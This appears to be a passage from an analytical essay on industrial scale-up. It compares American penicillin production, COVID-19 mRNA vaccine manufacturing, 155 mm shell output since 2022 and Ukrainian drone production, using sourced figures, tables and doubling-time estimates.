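The laboratory also found that corn steep liquor, a cheap by-product of processing maize, was an excellent food for the mould. To find a more productive strain, researchers tested moulds from kitchens, cheese factories and soil that Army pilots had collected around the world, as MIT Technology Review describes. The best strain came from a cantaloupe in a Peoria market, and it grew well in deep tanks.

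At the chemical company Pfizer, Jasper Kane argued for deep tanks because the company had already used them to make gluconic acid. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Pfizer's Penicillin Pioneers*, the directors worried about spending millions on tanks when someone else might find a cheaper method, but they agreed. Early in 1943 Pfizer bought an old ice factory in Brooklyn, which already had refrigeration equipment. New equipment was scarce, so the works superintendent, John McKeen, searched neighbouring states for second-hand boilers and lifts.

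The plant opened on 1 March 1944, about a year after the purchase, with fourteen 7,500-gallon tanks. (National Geographic's *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy* gives 9,000 gallons each.) It was soon making more penicillin in a month than Pfizer had made in all of 1943, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *ACS Honors Pfizer for WWII Penicillin Innovation* (2008). It supplied most of the penicillin that Allied troops took ashore on D-Day, three months after it opened.

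### Higher yields and more tanks

HistoryNet gives American penicillin output in units, which measure the drug's strength against bacteria.

| Year | Output, billion units | Doubling time since previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 | |
| 1944 | 1,633 | 1.9 months |
| 1945 | 7,052 | 5.7 months |

Monthly figures show even faster growth over a short period. American plants made 100 billion units of penicillin in May 1944, which Time's *Science* reported as 250 times the output of a year earlier. Output had doubled every month and a half on average, from a very low base.

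Three things determined output from the tanks:

monthly output = total tank volume × batches per month × units per gallon

Penicillin output depends on tank volume, the number of batches per tank, and the yield per gallon, multiplied together. New plants added tank volume, and better strains and growth media raised the yield. Because these factors multiply, a moderate improvement in each produces a very large increase in output. Output rose 78-fold between 1943 and 1944. If, hypothetically, yield per gallon had risen tenfold, the companies would have needed only about eight times as much tank volume, assuming the same number of batches per tank. The published production totals do not include yields per batch or the country's tank volume, so it isn't possible to calculate how much each contributed.

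Better strains, better media and a larger number of small vessels probably explain much of the early growth in American penicillin output. In July 1943 companies made as much penicillin as in the previous six months combined, eight months before Pfizer's Brooklyn tanks opened in March 1944. New tanks must have mattered a great deal that spring, when national output rose by a third between April and May. But the companies could build those tanks with confidence only because they had learned to grow the mould in tanks.

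### What each industry waited for

A lack of plants and equipment was the main cause of delay in the rubber programme. Germany was already using Buna S in tyres by 1938, and the Soviet Union had made synthetic rubber for more than ten years. The United States failed to take up a Soviet offer, made in February 1942, to exchange information. Accepting it might have saved some time, but even with perfect knowledge of the alcohol process, builders would have needed most of a year to get the first plant running, and the programme needed dozens.

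A lack of process knowledge was the main cause of delay in penicillin production. A unit is only 0.6 micrograms of the pure drug, so the output of 1945 weighed about four tonnes. One converted ice factory could supply much of an army with penicillin, but no single factory could have supplied as much of its rubber. The Brooklyn plant took about a year to prepare, so if Pfizer had known in 1941 what it knew in 1943, it could plausibly have had a similar plant running in 1942.

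McKeen's search for boilers shows that the contrast is not absolute. Some rubber processes were also not ready for full-scale production. The committee wanted about 60,000 tons of butyl, another synthetic rubber, in 1943, but the country made 1,373. Standard Oil finished its first butyl unit early that year, found serious faults, and did not settle on a satisfactory design until June 1944. A better strain of mould, by contrast, could raise penicillin output from the next batch in tanks already running.

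## COVID-19 mRNA vaccines

When the COVID-19 pandemic began, no regulator had authorised an mRNA vaccine and no company had made one on a large scale, according to Pfizer's *Shot of a Lifetime*. By the end of 2021 two producers had supplied about three billion doses. The larger was a partnership between the American drug company Pfizer and the German biotechnology firm BioNTech, and the other was Moderna, a Massachusetts start-up that had never brought a product to market. Both began setting up large-scale production before they knew whether their vaccines worked, and governments carried part of the risk.

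### From DNA to vial

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries instructions from a cell's genes to the parts of the cell that build proteins. The COVID-19 mRNA vaccines give cells instructions for making the virus's spike protein, which the immune system then learns to recognise. Production has six steps.

1. Technicians grow bacteria that contain plasmids, small rings of DNA that include the code for the spike protein. They extract the plasmids and cut them open to use as templates.
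2. They mix the templates with an enzyme and the building blocks of RNA, and the enzyme copies the DNA into mRNA. The reaction takes a few hours and yields a few milligrams of mRNA per millilitre, according to *mRNA vaccines in disease prevention and treatment*.
3. Purification removes the leftover DNA, enzymes and building blocks. It also removes double-stranded RNA, which can provoke too strong an immune reaction, as *Progress on therapeutic mRNA vaccines for cancer* explains.
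4. Machines mix the mRNA, in acidic water, with lipids (fatty molecules) dissolved in alcohol. The lipids form tiny particles around the mRNA, and filters then remove the alcohol.
5. The liquid passes through a sterile filter, and a filling line puts it into vials, caps them and labels them. The industry calls this "fill and finish".
6. Laboratories test each batch before the company can release it.

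*Advances in COVID-19 mRNA vaccine development* estimates that getting from mRNA synthesis to finished particles takes about 10 days, or about 40 days including testing and release. Pfizer's first commercial batches took about 110 days. Growing the DNA alone took 16 days, and Pfizer then had to ship frozen material from a plant in Missouri to one in Massachusetts, and then to a third in Michigan.

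### Why mRNA suited a fast ramp-up

A plant can make a lot of mRNA vaccine in small vessels. Moderna's original dose contained 100 micrograms of mRNA, so one gram was enough for 10,000 doses. Moderna (2022) reported shipping 807 million doses in 2021. If the reaction yielded three milligrams per millilitre and nothing was lost, those doses would have required about 27,000 litres of mixture over the year, roughly the volume of one of the fourteen penicillin tanks at Pfizer's wartime plant in Brooklyn. But at ten doses a vial, Moderna also needed about 80 million vials, so it still had to have large filling lines.

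Short production runs also helped. Xtalks reports that a batch of Pfizer's vaccine contained one to three million doses, so a failed batch wasted much less than 1% of a year's output. Makers of vaccines based on modified viruses, such as AstraZeneca's, had to wait for mammalian cells to multiply before they could fill a production tank. *Pandemic-response adenoviral vector and RNA vaccine manufacturing*, which models factories for both types of vaccine, identifies this wait as the bottleneck for the virus-based ones.

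The same equipment can also make nearly any mRNA of similar length with minor adjustments, according to *Streamlined and on-demand preparation of mRNA products on a universal integrated platform*. This let companies prepare for production while still comparing versions of the vaccine. Pfizer and BioNTech had worked together on an mRNA flu vaccine since 2018, and much of what they learned about the process probably carried over.

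### From the genetic sequence to three billion doses

Most of the dates below come from *How COVID-19 vaccine supply chains emerged in the midst of a pandemic* (Bown and Bollyky, 2021), which matches each vaccine to the plants that made it. The American supply figures and Pfizer-BioNTech's total come from *COVID-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022), which uses estimates by the data company Airfinity.

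| Date | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | China shares the genetic sequence of the virus | China shares the genetic sequence of the virus |
| February 2020 | | Ships its first doses for human trials |
| March 2020 | The two companies announce their partnership | |
| May 2020 | Pfizer starts clearing space in its own plants | Signs a ten-year contract with the manufacturer Lonza |
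| July 2020 | US orders 100 million doses, payable on delivery | US agrees to fund its final-stage trial |
| August 2020 | | US orders 100 million doses and pays part in advance |
| November 2020 | Pfizer halves its production target for the year | |
| December 2020 | UK authorises the vaccine on the 2nd, US on the 11th | US authorises the vaccine on the 18th |
| February 2021 | Marburg plant begins production; US supply reaches 48 million doses | US supply reaches 55 million doses |
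| December 2021 | Total supply passes 2.3 billion doses | Shipments for the year reach 807 million doses |

Pfizer and BioNTech had an authorised vaccine less than nine months after announcing their partnership. Early in 2021 they set a goal of 2 billion doses for the year, which they exceeded, so their output must have reached a rate of 2 billion doses a year at some point in 2021. They therefore reached that rate at most 21 months after announcing the partnership.

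Moderna's sales show growth during 2021 more clearly. Fortune's *Booster shots and a big jump in market value* (2021) reports figures for the first half of the year, and Drug Discovery and Development reports those for the fourth quarter. The first- and third-quarter figures follow by subtraction.

| Quarter of 2021 | Moderna doses, millions | Doubling time since previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 103 | |
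| April to June | 199 | 3.2 months |
| July to September | 208 | 47 months |
| October to December | 297 | 5.8 months |

The number of doses Moderna sold doubled every 5.9 months on average from the first quarter to the fourth. Sales lag somewhat behind production.

Production of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine grew faster from a smaller start. If Pfizer made the 50 million doses it had promised for 2020, supply in 2021 was about 45 times as large, which implies a doubling time of 2.2 months. That is close to the doubling times for synthetic rubber in 1943 and penicillin in 1944. All three figures make growth look faster than it was, because production in the first year ran for only a few months.

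Growth also differed between countries. By Bown's figures, Moderna's American plants supplied about 35 million doses in March 2021 but averaged about 23 million a month for the rest of the year. Pfizer's American plants kept growing, but its European network supplied nearly three times as many doses over the year. The slowdown in the United States is poor evidence of a technical limit, because the companies had good reason to expand in Europe instead. Under the 2020 contracts, the US government owned the first doses from American plants, and the companies could not be sure when they would be free to export.

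### The halved target and the 110-day batch

Pfizer cut its 2020 production target from 100 million doses to 50 million, enough for 25 million people. A spokeswoman told Reuters that scaling up the raw material supply had taken longer than expected and that trial results had come later than planned (*Pfizer says supply chain challenges contributed to slashed target for COVID-19 vaccine*). Some early batches of raw materials had also failed to meet quality standards, according to Bown and Bollyky. PharmTech reports that by early December, when the cut became widely known, Pfizer had finished changing its production lines and was making finished doses quickly.

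As with synthetic rubber in 1943, a short delay may explain the whole shortfall. In February 2021 a Pfizer vice-president, Chaz Calitri, said output had doubled in the previous month. If it was growing anywhere near that fast at the end of 2020, a delay of about a month would have been enough to cause the shortfall.

Calitri also said that Pfizer would soon cut the time to make a batch from 110 days to an average of 60 (Fierce Pharma, *Pfizer to nearly halve COVID-19 vaccine production timeline, sterile injectables VP says*). Making the DNA would take nine or ten days instead of 16. *Pfizer and BionTech Aim to Cut Vaccine Production Time* (CHEManager, 2021) notes that engineers normally spend years refining a process, but Pfizer's had gone straight into commercial production. Its engineers therefore still had many improvements to find.

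A shorter cycle does not always mean more output. The relation is

batches finished per day = batches in progress / days per batch

A plant with 11 batches in progress finishes one every 10 days if each takes 110 days, and one every 5.5 days if each takes 60, which is 83% more vaccine. But if the days saved were spent waiting for test results on finished vials, the machines would make no more than before. Patients would get each batch 50 days sooner, a one-time gain that is still valuable in a pandemic. Pfizer was also adding manufacturing lines at all three of its American plants, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Pfizer says it will cut COVID-19 vaccine production time by nearly half*, so the shorter cycle explains only part of its growth.

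### Building factories during the trials

Companies usually wait for the results of Phase 3, the last and largest trial, before they invest in a factory, because most vaccines fail. In 2020 governments paid some companies to start early. Economists call this spending "at risk", since the money is lost if the vaccine fails. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme, signed contracts worth about $18 billion for six vaccines in 2020, most of it before the first Phase 3 results arrived in November.

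Under its August 2020 contract, Moderna would receive $12.25 a dose for 100 million doses, plus $3 a dose if regulators authorised the vaccine by 31 January 2021. Pfizer took less government money. The United States agreed to pay it $19.50 a dose, but only on delivery of authorised doses, so Pfizer would have lost its own investment if the trial had failed. BioNTech, however, received €375 million from the German government and €100 million in European Union financing.

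Even an order with no advance payment can encourage a company to build a factory. Once the factory exists, governments have a reason to bargain the price down to little more than the cost of making each dose. Bown explains that companies expecting this will build too little capacity, and that a binding order at a fixed price removes much of this worry.

Moderna saved months by hiring Lonza before its vaccine was authorised. Moderna shipped its first trial doses less than two months after China published the virus's genetic sequence, and trials and regulatory review took most of the next ten months. Lonza began large-scale production in New Hampshire before the end of 2020, at most eight months after signing the contract. If Moderna had waited for authorisation in December before hiring Lonza, the same eight-month lead time would have pushed large-scale production back to about August 2021.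 Moderna had sold 302 million doses by the end of June 2021.

Trials determined when the first people were vaccinated, and manufacturing limited how many could be vaccinated for months afterwards. Faster trials alone would have let vaccination start earlier, but with few doses. If Moderna had shown that its vaccine worked by the summer of 2020, its only plant for making doses would have been a small one in Massachusetts, built to supply trials.

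By July 2021 the United States had also spent more than $3 billion on vaccines that its regulator had not authorised. This was reasonable insurance, because nobody knew in mid-2020 that the two mRNA vaccines would do so well.

### Lipids, filters, filling lines and people

The lipids were a new supply problem because no one had needed them in such quantities before. BioNTech licensed the lipid technology from the Canadian company Acuitas, and Pfizer bought the lipids from a subsidiary of the British firm Croda under a contract signed only in November 2020. Pfizer and BioNTech later added Evonik, Merck KGaA and Exelead as suppliers, and Pfizer began making some lipids itself. Moderna had an easier start because it had already worked with its supplier, CordenPharma.

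Wrapping the mRNA in lipids could also limit output. This step is the bottleneck for mRNA plants in the model in *Pandemic-response adenoviral vector and RNA vaccine manufacturing*. A plant can relieve it with more or larger mixing machines. Putting less mRNA in each dose helps even more, since halving the amount doubles the number of doses. Moderna expected a smaller gain. In August 2021 it forecast up to 2 billion doses for 2022 if regulators chose a 100-microgram booster and up to 3 billion if they chose a 50-microgram one, AlphaStreet reports. The company may have expected filling or some other step to limit output, or assumed that many people would still need the full dose.

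Filters and disposable plastic bags were scarce because every vaccine maker wanted them at once. The bags line mixing tanks and bioreactors, so workers don't have to sterilise a steel vessel between batches. In May 2021 ABEC, a bag supplier, had a lead time of 16 to 18 weeks, and its customers reported waits of 10 to 12 months from other suppliers. Pfizer recycled used filters of one special type to extend its supply.

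The US government's main tool was the priority rating, a legal right under the Defense Production Act of 1950 to go to the front of a supplier's queue. Pfizer refused a rating in July 2020, while the other five Warp Speed vaccines received one. By December its chief executive was publicly asking for help because some components were critically short, and Pfizer got a rating with its second order on 22 December. An ordinary rating does not cover equipment for expanding a plant, so in February 2021 the government extended Pfizer's rating to cover filling pumps and filtration units.

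Priority ratings moved scarce supplies from one buyer to another without increasing the total. They may also have discouraged suppliers from expanding, as Bown argues, because a supplier could not charge more for a rated order. Subsidies for new capacity addressed the shortage more directly, but they were small in this part of the supply chain. The government gave Cytiva about $32 million in October 2020 for bags, bioreactors and cell-culture supplies, and Meissner $13 million in April 2021 for filters. Together, these awards equal about 0.25% of the $18 billion it committed to the vaccines themselves.

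Officials planned ahead for glass vials and syringes, spending hundreds of millions of dollars on them in 2020. It was much easier to predict the need for syringes than to predict which filter a new production process would run short of. The federal government also knew less about Pfizer's suppliers than about other vaccine makers' suppliers, because Pfizer's first contract did not allow an official to observe its production.

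Both producers relied increasingly on partner firms to fill vials. Moderna started with Catalent in Indiana and Rovi in Spain, then added Baxter, Sanofi, Thermo Fisher and Recipharm. Some of this capacity was diverted from other patients' drugs. A priority-rated vaccine order forced Catalent to break its contract for filling Tepezza, a drug for thyroid eye disease.

Regulators helped increase supply by allowing more doses per vial. In January 2021 the European regulator confirmed that workers could draw six doses instead of five from a Pfizer vial. That raised supply by 20% without any more mRNA, lipids or glass, because the extra dose had previously been left in the vial. In April the American regulator let Moderna put up to 15 doses in a vial that had held 10. The extra doses still needed more mRNA and lipids, so this change increased only the capacity of the filling lines.

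Trained staff were the hardest input to increase quickly. "The bottleneck right now is people," Moderna's chief executive said in spring 2021, when Lonza could not find enough skilled workers for its European plants. Moderna asked the Swiss government to speed up work visas and tried to borrow specialists from other companies. Pfizer had less trouble because it already ran several plants. In May 2020 it announced it would spend $150 million making room in four of them and would move more of its existing medicines to outside contractors, in effect freeing its own staff to make the new vaccine.

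### Marburg and Lonza

BioNTech had a production site at Mainz but needed far more capacity, so it bought a working plant at Marburg, also in Germany, from the Swiss drug company Novartis. The plant became operational in February 2021, 11 months after BioNTech announced its partnership with Pfizer, so the purchase and refit together probably took less than a year. In May 2021 BioNTech announced a new plant in Singapore, which it did not expect to be operational until 2023, at least 19 months later. The two timelines are not fully comparable, because vaccines were already available by May 2021 and the need was less urgent. But buying the Marburg plant gave BioNTech a suitable building and a trained workforce at once, and such sites were rare in early 2021. BioNTech's chief executive, Uğur Şahin, said that specialised factories able to start making the vaccine "tomorrow" were not sitting unused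 around the world.

Moderna instead turned to Lonza, one of the largest firms that make drugs for other companies. On 1 May 2020, Lonza agreed to install lines for the vaccine in New Hampshire and at Visp in Switzerland. The New Hampshire site had a planned capacity of 100 million doses a year and started large-scale production in 2020. At Visp, three lines with a combined capacity of 300 million doses a year were still not producing in early January 2021.

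Both sites had the same contractor, product and starting date, but only the New Hampshire site had American funding at risk. Bown and Bollyky think this is why it began production earlier. This is plausible, but the Visp site was also a larger project, and Lonza had trouble finding staff there.

By the second quarter of 2021, Moderna was selling doses at an annual rate of about 800 million, double the planned capacity of Lonza's four lines. Reaching the originally planned rate therefore took about a year. That is less than half the average time for new wartime aircraft plants, but Lonza was installing small equipment at existing sites.

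### Contamination at Emergent

The American government also had its own reserve capacity. In 2012 it had set up centres that could make vaccines in an emergency, one of them with Emergent BioSolutions in Maryland. In May 2020 it signed a $628 million contract with Emergent, whose Baltimore plant later made the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. Both use modified viruses grown in living cells, so neither is an mRNA vaccine.

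In March 2021 the *New York Times* reported that up to 15 million Johnson & Johnson doses had been ruined. Investigators blamed poor quality control and cross-contamination between that vaccine and AstraZeneca's, which was made at the same plant. Production halted for about four months, AstraZeneca's vaccine was moved elsewhere, and Johnson & Johnson took over running the plant. About 195 million Johnson & Johnson doses and 105 million AstraZeneca doses were eventually destroyed because they were contaminated or had expired. American plants supplied only about 1 billion COVID-19 vaccine doses in total in 2021.

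Replacing the lost production was slow even with an expert partner. In March 2021 Merck, one of the world's largest drug companies, agreed to help make the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Merck could not fill vials in Pennsylvania until seven months later, and the North Carolina plant it was refitting to make the vaccine substance produced nothing that year.

Emergent and Lonza were both contractors making another company's product, so the use of a contractor can't by itself explain Emergent's failure. Emergent made two virus-based vaccines in one plant, which was riskier than making mRNA because mRNA production involves no live virus that could spread from one product to the other. Emergent was also poorly managed. A government can pay to keep a plant ready, but the staff may have little practice running it at large scale.

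### How much more capacity would have been worth

Bown cites a model by Ahuja and colleagues (2021), who estimated that the American government should have spent more than three times as much on vaccines in 2020 and spread the money over 27 candidates instead of six. With hindsight, most of the extra candidates would have been unnecessary, but officials had to choose without knowing which would succeed.

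The estimate may be so high because production lines cost little compared with the pandemic's losses. Each of Lonza's Swiss lines cost about $80 million and could make 100 million doses a year, or 80 cents per dose of annual capacity. At that price, lines for another billion doses a year would cost $800 million. Suppose the pandemic was costing the world $1 trillion a year, which is probably too low, since Bown puts the losses in the trillions. The new lines would then pay for themselves if they ended the losses seven hours sooner. Lipids, filling and staff would add to the cost, but even if the total were ten times higher, the lines would only need to end the losses about three days sooner.

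More money might not have bought the capacity in time, because companies were waiting up to a year for bags and another vaccine plant would mostly have taken bags from existing plants. Extra spending in 2020 would have had to reach the makers of bags, filters and lipids as well as the vaccine companies, and officials did not yet know which of these supplies would run short. The benefit of tripling the budget would therefore probably have been smaller than an estimate based only on the cost of production lines, though still far larger than the expense.

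Private companies had little reason to build this much capacity. Factories that could make enough vaccine to end the pandemic quickly would soon be idle, and so would their suppliers' factories. Bown thinks the United States could have paid Pfizer and Moderna to expand early in 2021, once it was clear that their vaccines worked. It did order 500 million Pfizer doses for poorer countries that July, but apparently without requiring the company to add capacity, so the order had to wait behind earlier ones.

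### What remained after the emergency

Some of the capacity was wasted even while vaccines were scarce. CureVac, another German company, arranged a network of partners to produce up to a billion doses a year of its own mRNA vaccine. The vaccine performed badly in its final trial in June 2021, and no one used the network to make a successful vaccine, although much of the manufacturing process was similar.

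It is unclear how much of the rest was still usable in 2025 and 2026. The same process can make other products, such as the mRNA vaccines researchers are developing to treat cancer. But treating cancer patients takes far fewer doses than vaccinating most of the world's population, so it would use only a small part of the 2021 network. Restarting the rest would take trained staff and materials. According to *Unpacking the mRNA Supply Chain*, the plasmids, enzymes and lipids still come from a limited number of suppliers.

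## Shells and drones since Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Two vaccine producers went from almost nothing to three billion doses in less than two years. The US Army already knew how to make artillery shells and has been trying since 2022 to increase production sevenfold, but after four years it was making about two and a half times as many. During the war, Ukraine's drone output rose from at most a few hundred thousand a year to several million.

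### American shell output

The 155 mm shell is the standard round for howitzers across NATO. One plant forges and machines its steel body, another fills it with explosive, and the gun needs a separate propelling charge to fire it. In February 2022 the US Army was producing about 14,000 rounds a month. The United States has since sent more than 3 million rounds to Ukraine (Vandiver 2026). Making that many at the February 2022 rate would have taken about 18 years.

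The US Army aimed to make 100,000 155mm shells a month, and a Pentagon plan set a deadline of October 2025. The output figures and forecasts below come from Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*, Minadeo's *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (2025) and Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026).

| Date | Rounds a month | The Army's next forecast |
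|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | about 14,000 | |
| 2023 | 28,000 | 70,000 to 80,000 by the end of 2024 |
| Summer 2024 | 40,000 | 100,000 by December 2025 |
| July 2025 | 40,000 | 100,000 by mid-2026 |
| March 2026 | 36,000 | part of the 100,000 depends on suppliers due by December 2028 |

Output doubled about every 20 months until the summer of 2024 and then stopped growing. The figure for March 2026 comes from the Pentagon's inspector general, who may count rounds differently from the Army's spokesmen, so it isn't clear that production fell.

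### What held the shells back

The inspector general found that the steel bodies were the main obstacle to reaching 100,000 rounds. Four plants were supposed to supply them.

| Plant | Planned bodies a month | Made in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
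| Total | 101,000 | 46,000 |

General Dynamics received the contract for the Mesquite plant in November 2022 and opened it in May 2024. At the opening, the Army secretary said she was confident of reaching 100,000 shells a month by the end of the year, according to Roaten's *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*. Almost two years and $469 million later, the plant had not made one shell body that met the specification.

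The company had bought machinery for an older shell and tried to adapt it to the current one, which is slightly longer and heavier. Altman reports in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (2026) that Army officials expected this to be quicker than ordering new machines because the equipment was already available. The Detroit arsenal had switched between two similar tanks in 1942 without interrupting production, but it did so on a working line, while Mesquite was starting an unproven process in a new plant. General Dynamics is now replacing much of the equipment, reportedly with $200 million of its own money, and the Army has reduced the plant's target to 20,000 a month.

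The Army had also relied heavily on one company. General Dynamics runs every plant in the table except Ingersoll, so it was responsible for 86,000 of the planned 101,000 bodies and 50,000 of the 55,000-body shortfall. The Army gave it the Mesquite contract without competition. Officials at Scranton told the inspectors that this worried them, though the Army's contracting office says nobody raised concerns with the office at the time.

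Shell bodies were probably not the only limit. In March, the working plants made about 10,000 more of them than the Army finished as complete rounds, although some may have been waiting to be filled. Propelling charges had limited output earlier in the expansion. The Army had to import high-grade nitrocellulose for them, and the delays led it to bring back an older type of ammunition, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Roaten reported that production of explosives and propellants was also taking a long time to start up in 2024. In Defense Daily's *Army's Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*, an Army spokesman explained the postponement by citing "supply chains, raw materials, et cetera."

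The Army's capacity to fill shells is now growing faster than its supply of shell bodies. A new filling plant at Camden, Arkansas, has a planned capacity of 50,000 rounds a month, and the Army expects to be able to fill a total of 140,000 a month by December 2027. Its current plans would supply only about 100,000 bodies a month, and that figure assumes that the Mesquite plant works and that new suppliers provide 9,000 of them by December 2028. Unless the Army secures more bodies, over a quarter of the filling capacity will go unused.

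### New capacity in Germany and France

The German arms maker Rheinmetall has built a plant at Unterlüß, in Lower Saxony, with nearly the same planned output as the one in Mesquite. The dates come from UNN's *The new Rheinmetall plant has already delivered tens of thousands* (2026).

| Date | Unterlüß plant |
|---|---|
| About May 2024 | Construction begins, counting back 15 months from the opening |
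| 27 August 2025 | Official opening |
| July 2026 | First batch for Ukraine reported, a "low five-digit number" |
| 2026 | 140,000 shells expected for the year |
| 2027 | Planned capacity of 350,000 a year |

If the plant reaches full capacity in 2027 as planned, it will have taken between 32 and 43 months from the start of construction, compared with an average of 31 months for new American aircraft plants during the Second World War. Rheinmetall built the plant quickly, so much of that time has come after it opened.

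France made 30,000 shells in 2022 and now makes 60,000 a year, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (2026). The country plans to reach 150,000 in 2029 by adding machining lines and a new installation for pouring explosives. But Forges de Tarbes, the only French company that can make the hollow shell bodies, went into receivership on 26 October 2026, less than three weeks before the government placed the order for the expansion. Officials are discussing a takeover with four possible buyers.

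### Orders that came late

France ordered this expansion on 12 November 2026, more than four and a half years after the invasion. It expects the work to take two to three years, which is less time than it waited to place the order. If it had placed the same order in November 2022 and the work had taken as long, it would have been making 150,000 shells a year in 2025.

The United States moved sooner but still ordered important plants late. In August 2025, three and a half years after the invasion, it signed a $635 million contract for a new artillery complex in Iowa (Chambers, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*, 2025). The contractor still had to design the plant.

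Orders placed before the crisis may matter even more. Loidolt's *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (2025) compares four guided weapons that the United States sent to Ukraine. The Army was quick to get funding and sign contracts for all four, but production grew by very different amounts.

| Weapon | Buying before the war | Production, 2022 to 2024 |
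|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE interceptor | More than 1,000 from 2015 to 2021 | Up more than 100% |
| GMLRS guided rocket | More than 26,000 from 2017 to 2021, including foreign orders | Up 40% |
| Javelin anti-tank missile | Barely enough to keep the line open | Up 14% |
| Stinger anti-aircraft missile | None by the US military for 18 years | New missiles not due before mid-2026 |

The Pentagon issued a contract for Stinger missiles within 20 days of receiving the money in May 2022. But some parts of the missile's seeker were no longer sold, so engineers had to redesign them, and most of the people who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired. The manufacturer of the Patriot interceptor had begun enlarging its factory in 2019 and finished in late 2022, just as the extra demand arrived.

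Four weapons are a small sample, and Loidolt did not choose them at random. The Army may also have bought more Patriot interceptors before the war because it already expected to need them, in which case some of the growth would have happened anyway. Still, the Stinger case shows fairly directly that a fast contract can't make up for a production line left idle for years.

When orders are irregular, a company that expects them to stop has little reason to pay for spare machines, keep skilled workers or develop another supplier. Loidolt cites a 2010s study of 35 important munitions, which found that 98% of the critical components lower in their supply chains had only one supplier each.

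### Counting Ukraine's drones

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching live video from its camera. Ukrainian units mostly use them as weapons that are destroyed on impact, so the units need a constant supply. Official statements mix figures for drones made, drones delivered and drones that factories could make, and some cover only FPV drones while others cover every type.

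| Year | All drones made in Ukraine | FPV drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | probably under 500,000 | |
| 2023 | 800,000 | |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | about 1.2 million delivered, about 2 million made |
| 2025 | at least 4 million | about 3 million delivered |
| 2026 | 7 million planned in January | 8 to 9 million, by one soldier's estimate |

The totals from 2023 onwards come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026), and the deliveries from Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025). The 2022 figure is a rough calculation from sales in *Game of drones* (2025), a study by the Polish research institute OSW. Ukrainian makers sold drones worth 14.1 billion hryvnias in 2022 and 23.6 billion in 2023. If the average price was the same in both years, they made about 480,000 drones in 2022. The true number was probably lower,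 because cheap FPV drones were a smaller share of the total then.

Total output therefore doubled about every 10 months between 2023 and 2025. It grew 2.75-fold in 2024 and at least 1.8-fold in 2025.

Estimates for 2026 vary widely. In January, the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine estimated in *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026) that the country's factories could make more than 8 million FPV drones a year if they had enough orders and parts. Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, gave an estimate of 8 to 9 million FPV drones, quoted in UA.News's *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). President Zelensky said in July that Ukraine was already producing 10 million drones of all types a year, while independent analysts cited by TechRadar expected 5 to 6 million.

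Delivery figures make the higher estimates somewhat more believable. In October 2026 the defence ministry said its procurement agency's deliveries of FPV drones had risen almost 3.7-fold. The agency delivered 2.4 million in all of 2025, according to ArmyInform, the ministry's news service. If it had delivered three-quarters of those by the same date in 2025, the increase would mean about 6.7 million by October 2026. The number would be smaller if deliveries sped up late in 2025, as they probably did. The ministry also did not clearly say which periods it was comparing.

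### Workshops and Chinese parts

Early in the war the Ukrainian army had too little money for drones, so volunteers raised funds and many people began assembling drones in home workshops. The number of new companies registering to make aircraft, nearly all of them drone makers, rose from 41 in 2022 to 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024. By January 2026 more than 160 companies were making FPV drones. Divided equally among that many companies, the 3 million FPV drones delivered in 2025 come to about 50 a day each.

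This growth was possible without large factories because the workshops mainly assembled parts they bought. Other factories already made the motors, batteries, cameras, antennas and circuit boards in quantity, largely for civilian products. A new workshop could therefore start without waiting for a forge or a special building. Small sites were also harder for Russia to destroy, and they could adapt drones to a particular unit's needs.

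Having so many makers also caused problems. OSW reports that Ukraine's drone forces were using more than 250 models, which differed in quality and in how crews operated them. In December 2024 the government began requiring a certificate for each model, which slowed purchases and created opportunities for corruption. In 2025 the ministry began ordering FPV drones by technical requirements instead of model names, according to Ukrinform's *One million FPV drones delivered to Ukrainian army this year* (2025). A manufacturer could then change its design and keep its contract if the new version met the requirements. Like the makers of the proximity fuze, Ukrainian firms had a small product that they could test and change quickly.

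Many of the parts came from China. OSW lists Chinese motors, batteries, carbon fibre and electronics, and says about 90% of the optical fibre on the market is Chinese. Some drones trail a fibre instead of using radio, so that the enemy can't jam them. Ukraine also imported nearly 600,000 finished light drones from China in 2024, mostly camera drones for reconnaissance.

OSW thinks a complete Chinese embargo is unlikely. Zelensky said in May 2025 that China had stopped supplying drones to Ukraine, but customs records did not show a halt, and most imports arrive through other countries, particularly Poland. Prices have been a more immediate problem. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) reports that the price of optical fibre rose and fluctuated by two to six times. This disrupted contracts until the ministry let prices adjust.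 Even so, the army received about 344,000 fibre-optic drones in under four months of 2026, at roughly three times the monthly rate of 2025.

Ukraine's figures are therefore good evidence of how quickly many small firms can expand assembly, but much weaker evidence of how quickly a country could build the whole supply chain, because the factories that made the parts already existed and served customers worldwide.

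### When drone makers lacked orders

Ukraine's drone makers could often have produced more than the government bought. An adviser to Zelensky said in March 2025 that they could make 5 million FPV drones a year but had made only 2 million in 2024 because they lacked contracts, according to Scroll.media's *Ukraine Can Produce 10 Million Drones Per Year*. Bukvy's *State contracts must get Ukrainian army 1.6 million drones* reports that late in 2024 the government had contracts for only 155,205 drones of all kinds for 2025. Without orders for the coming months, a workshop has little reason to buy a year's supply of motors or train more people.

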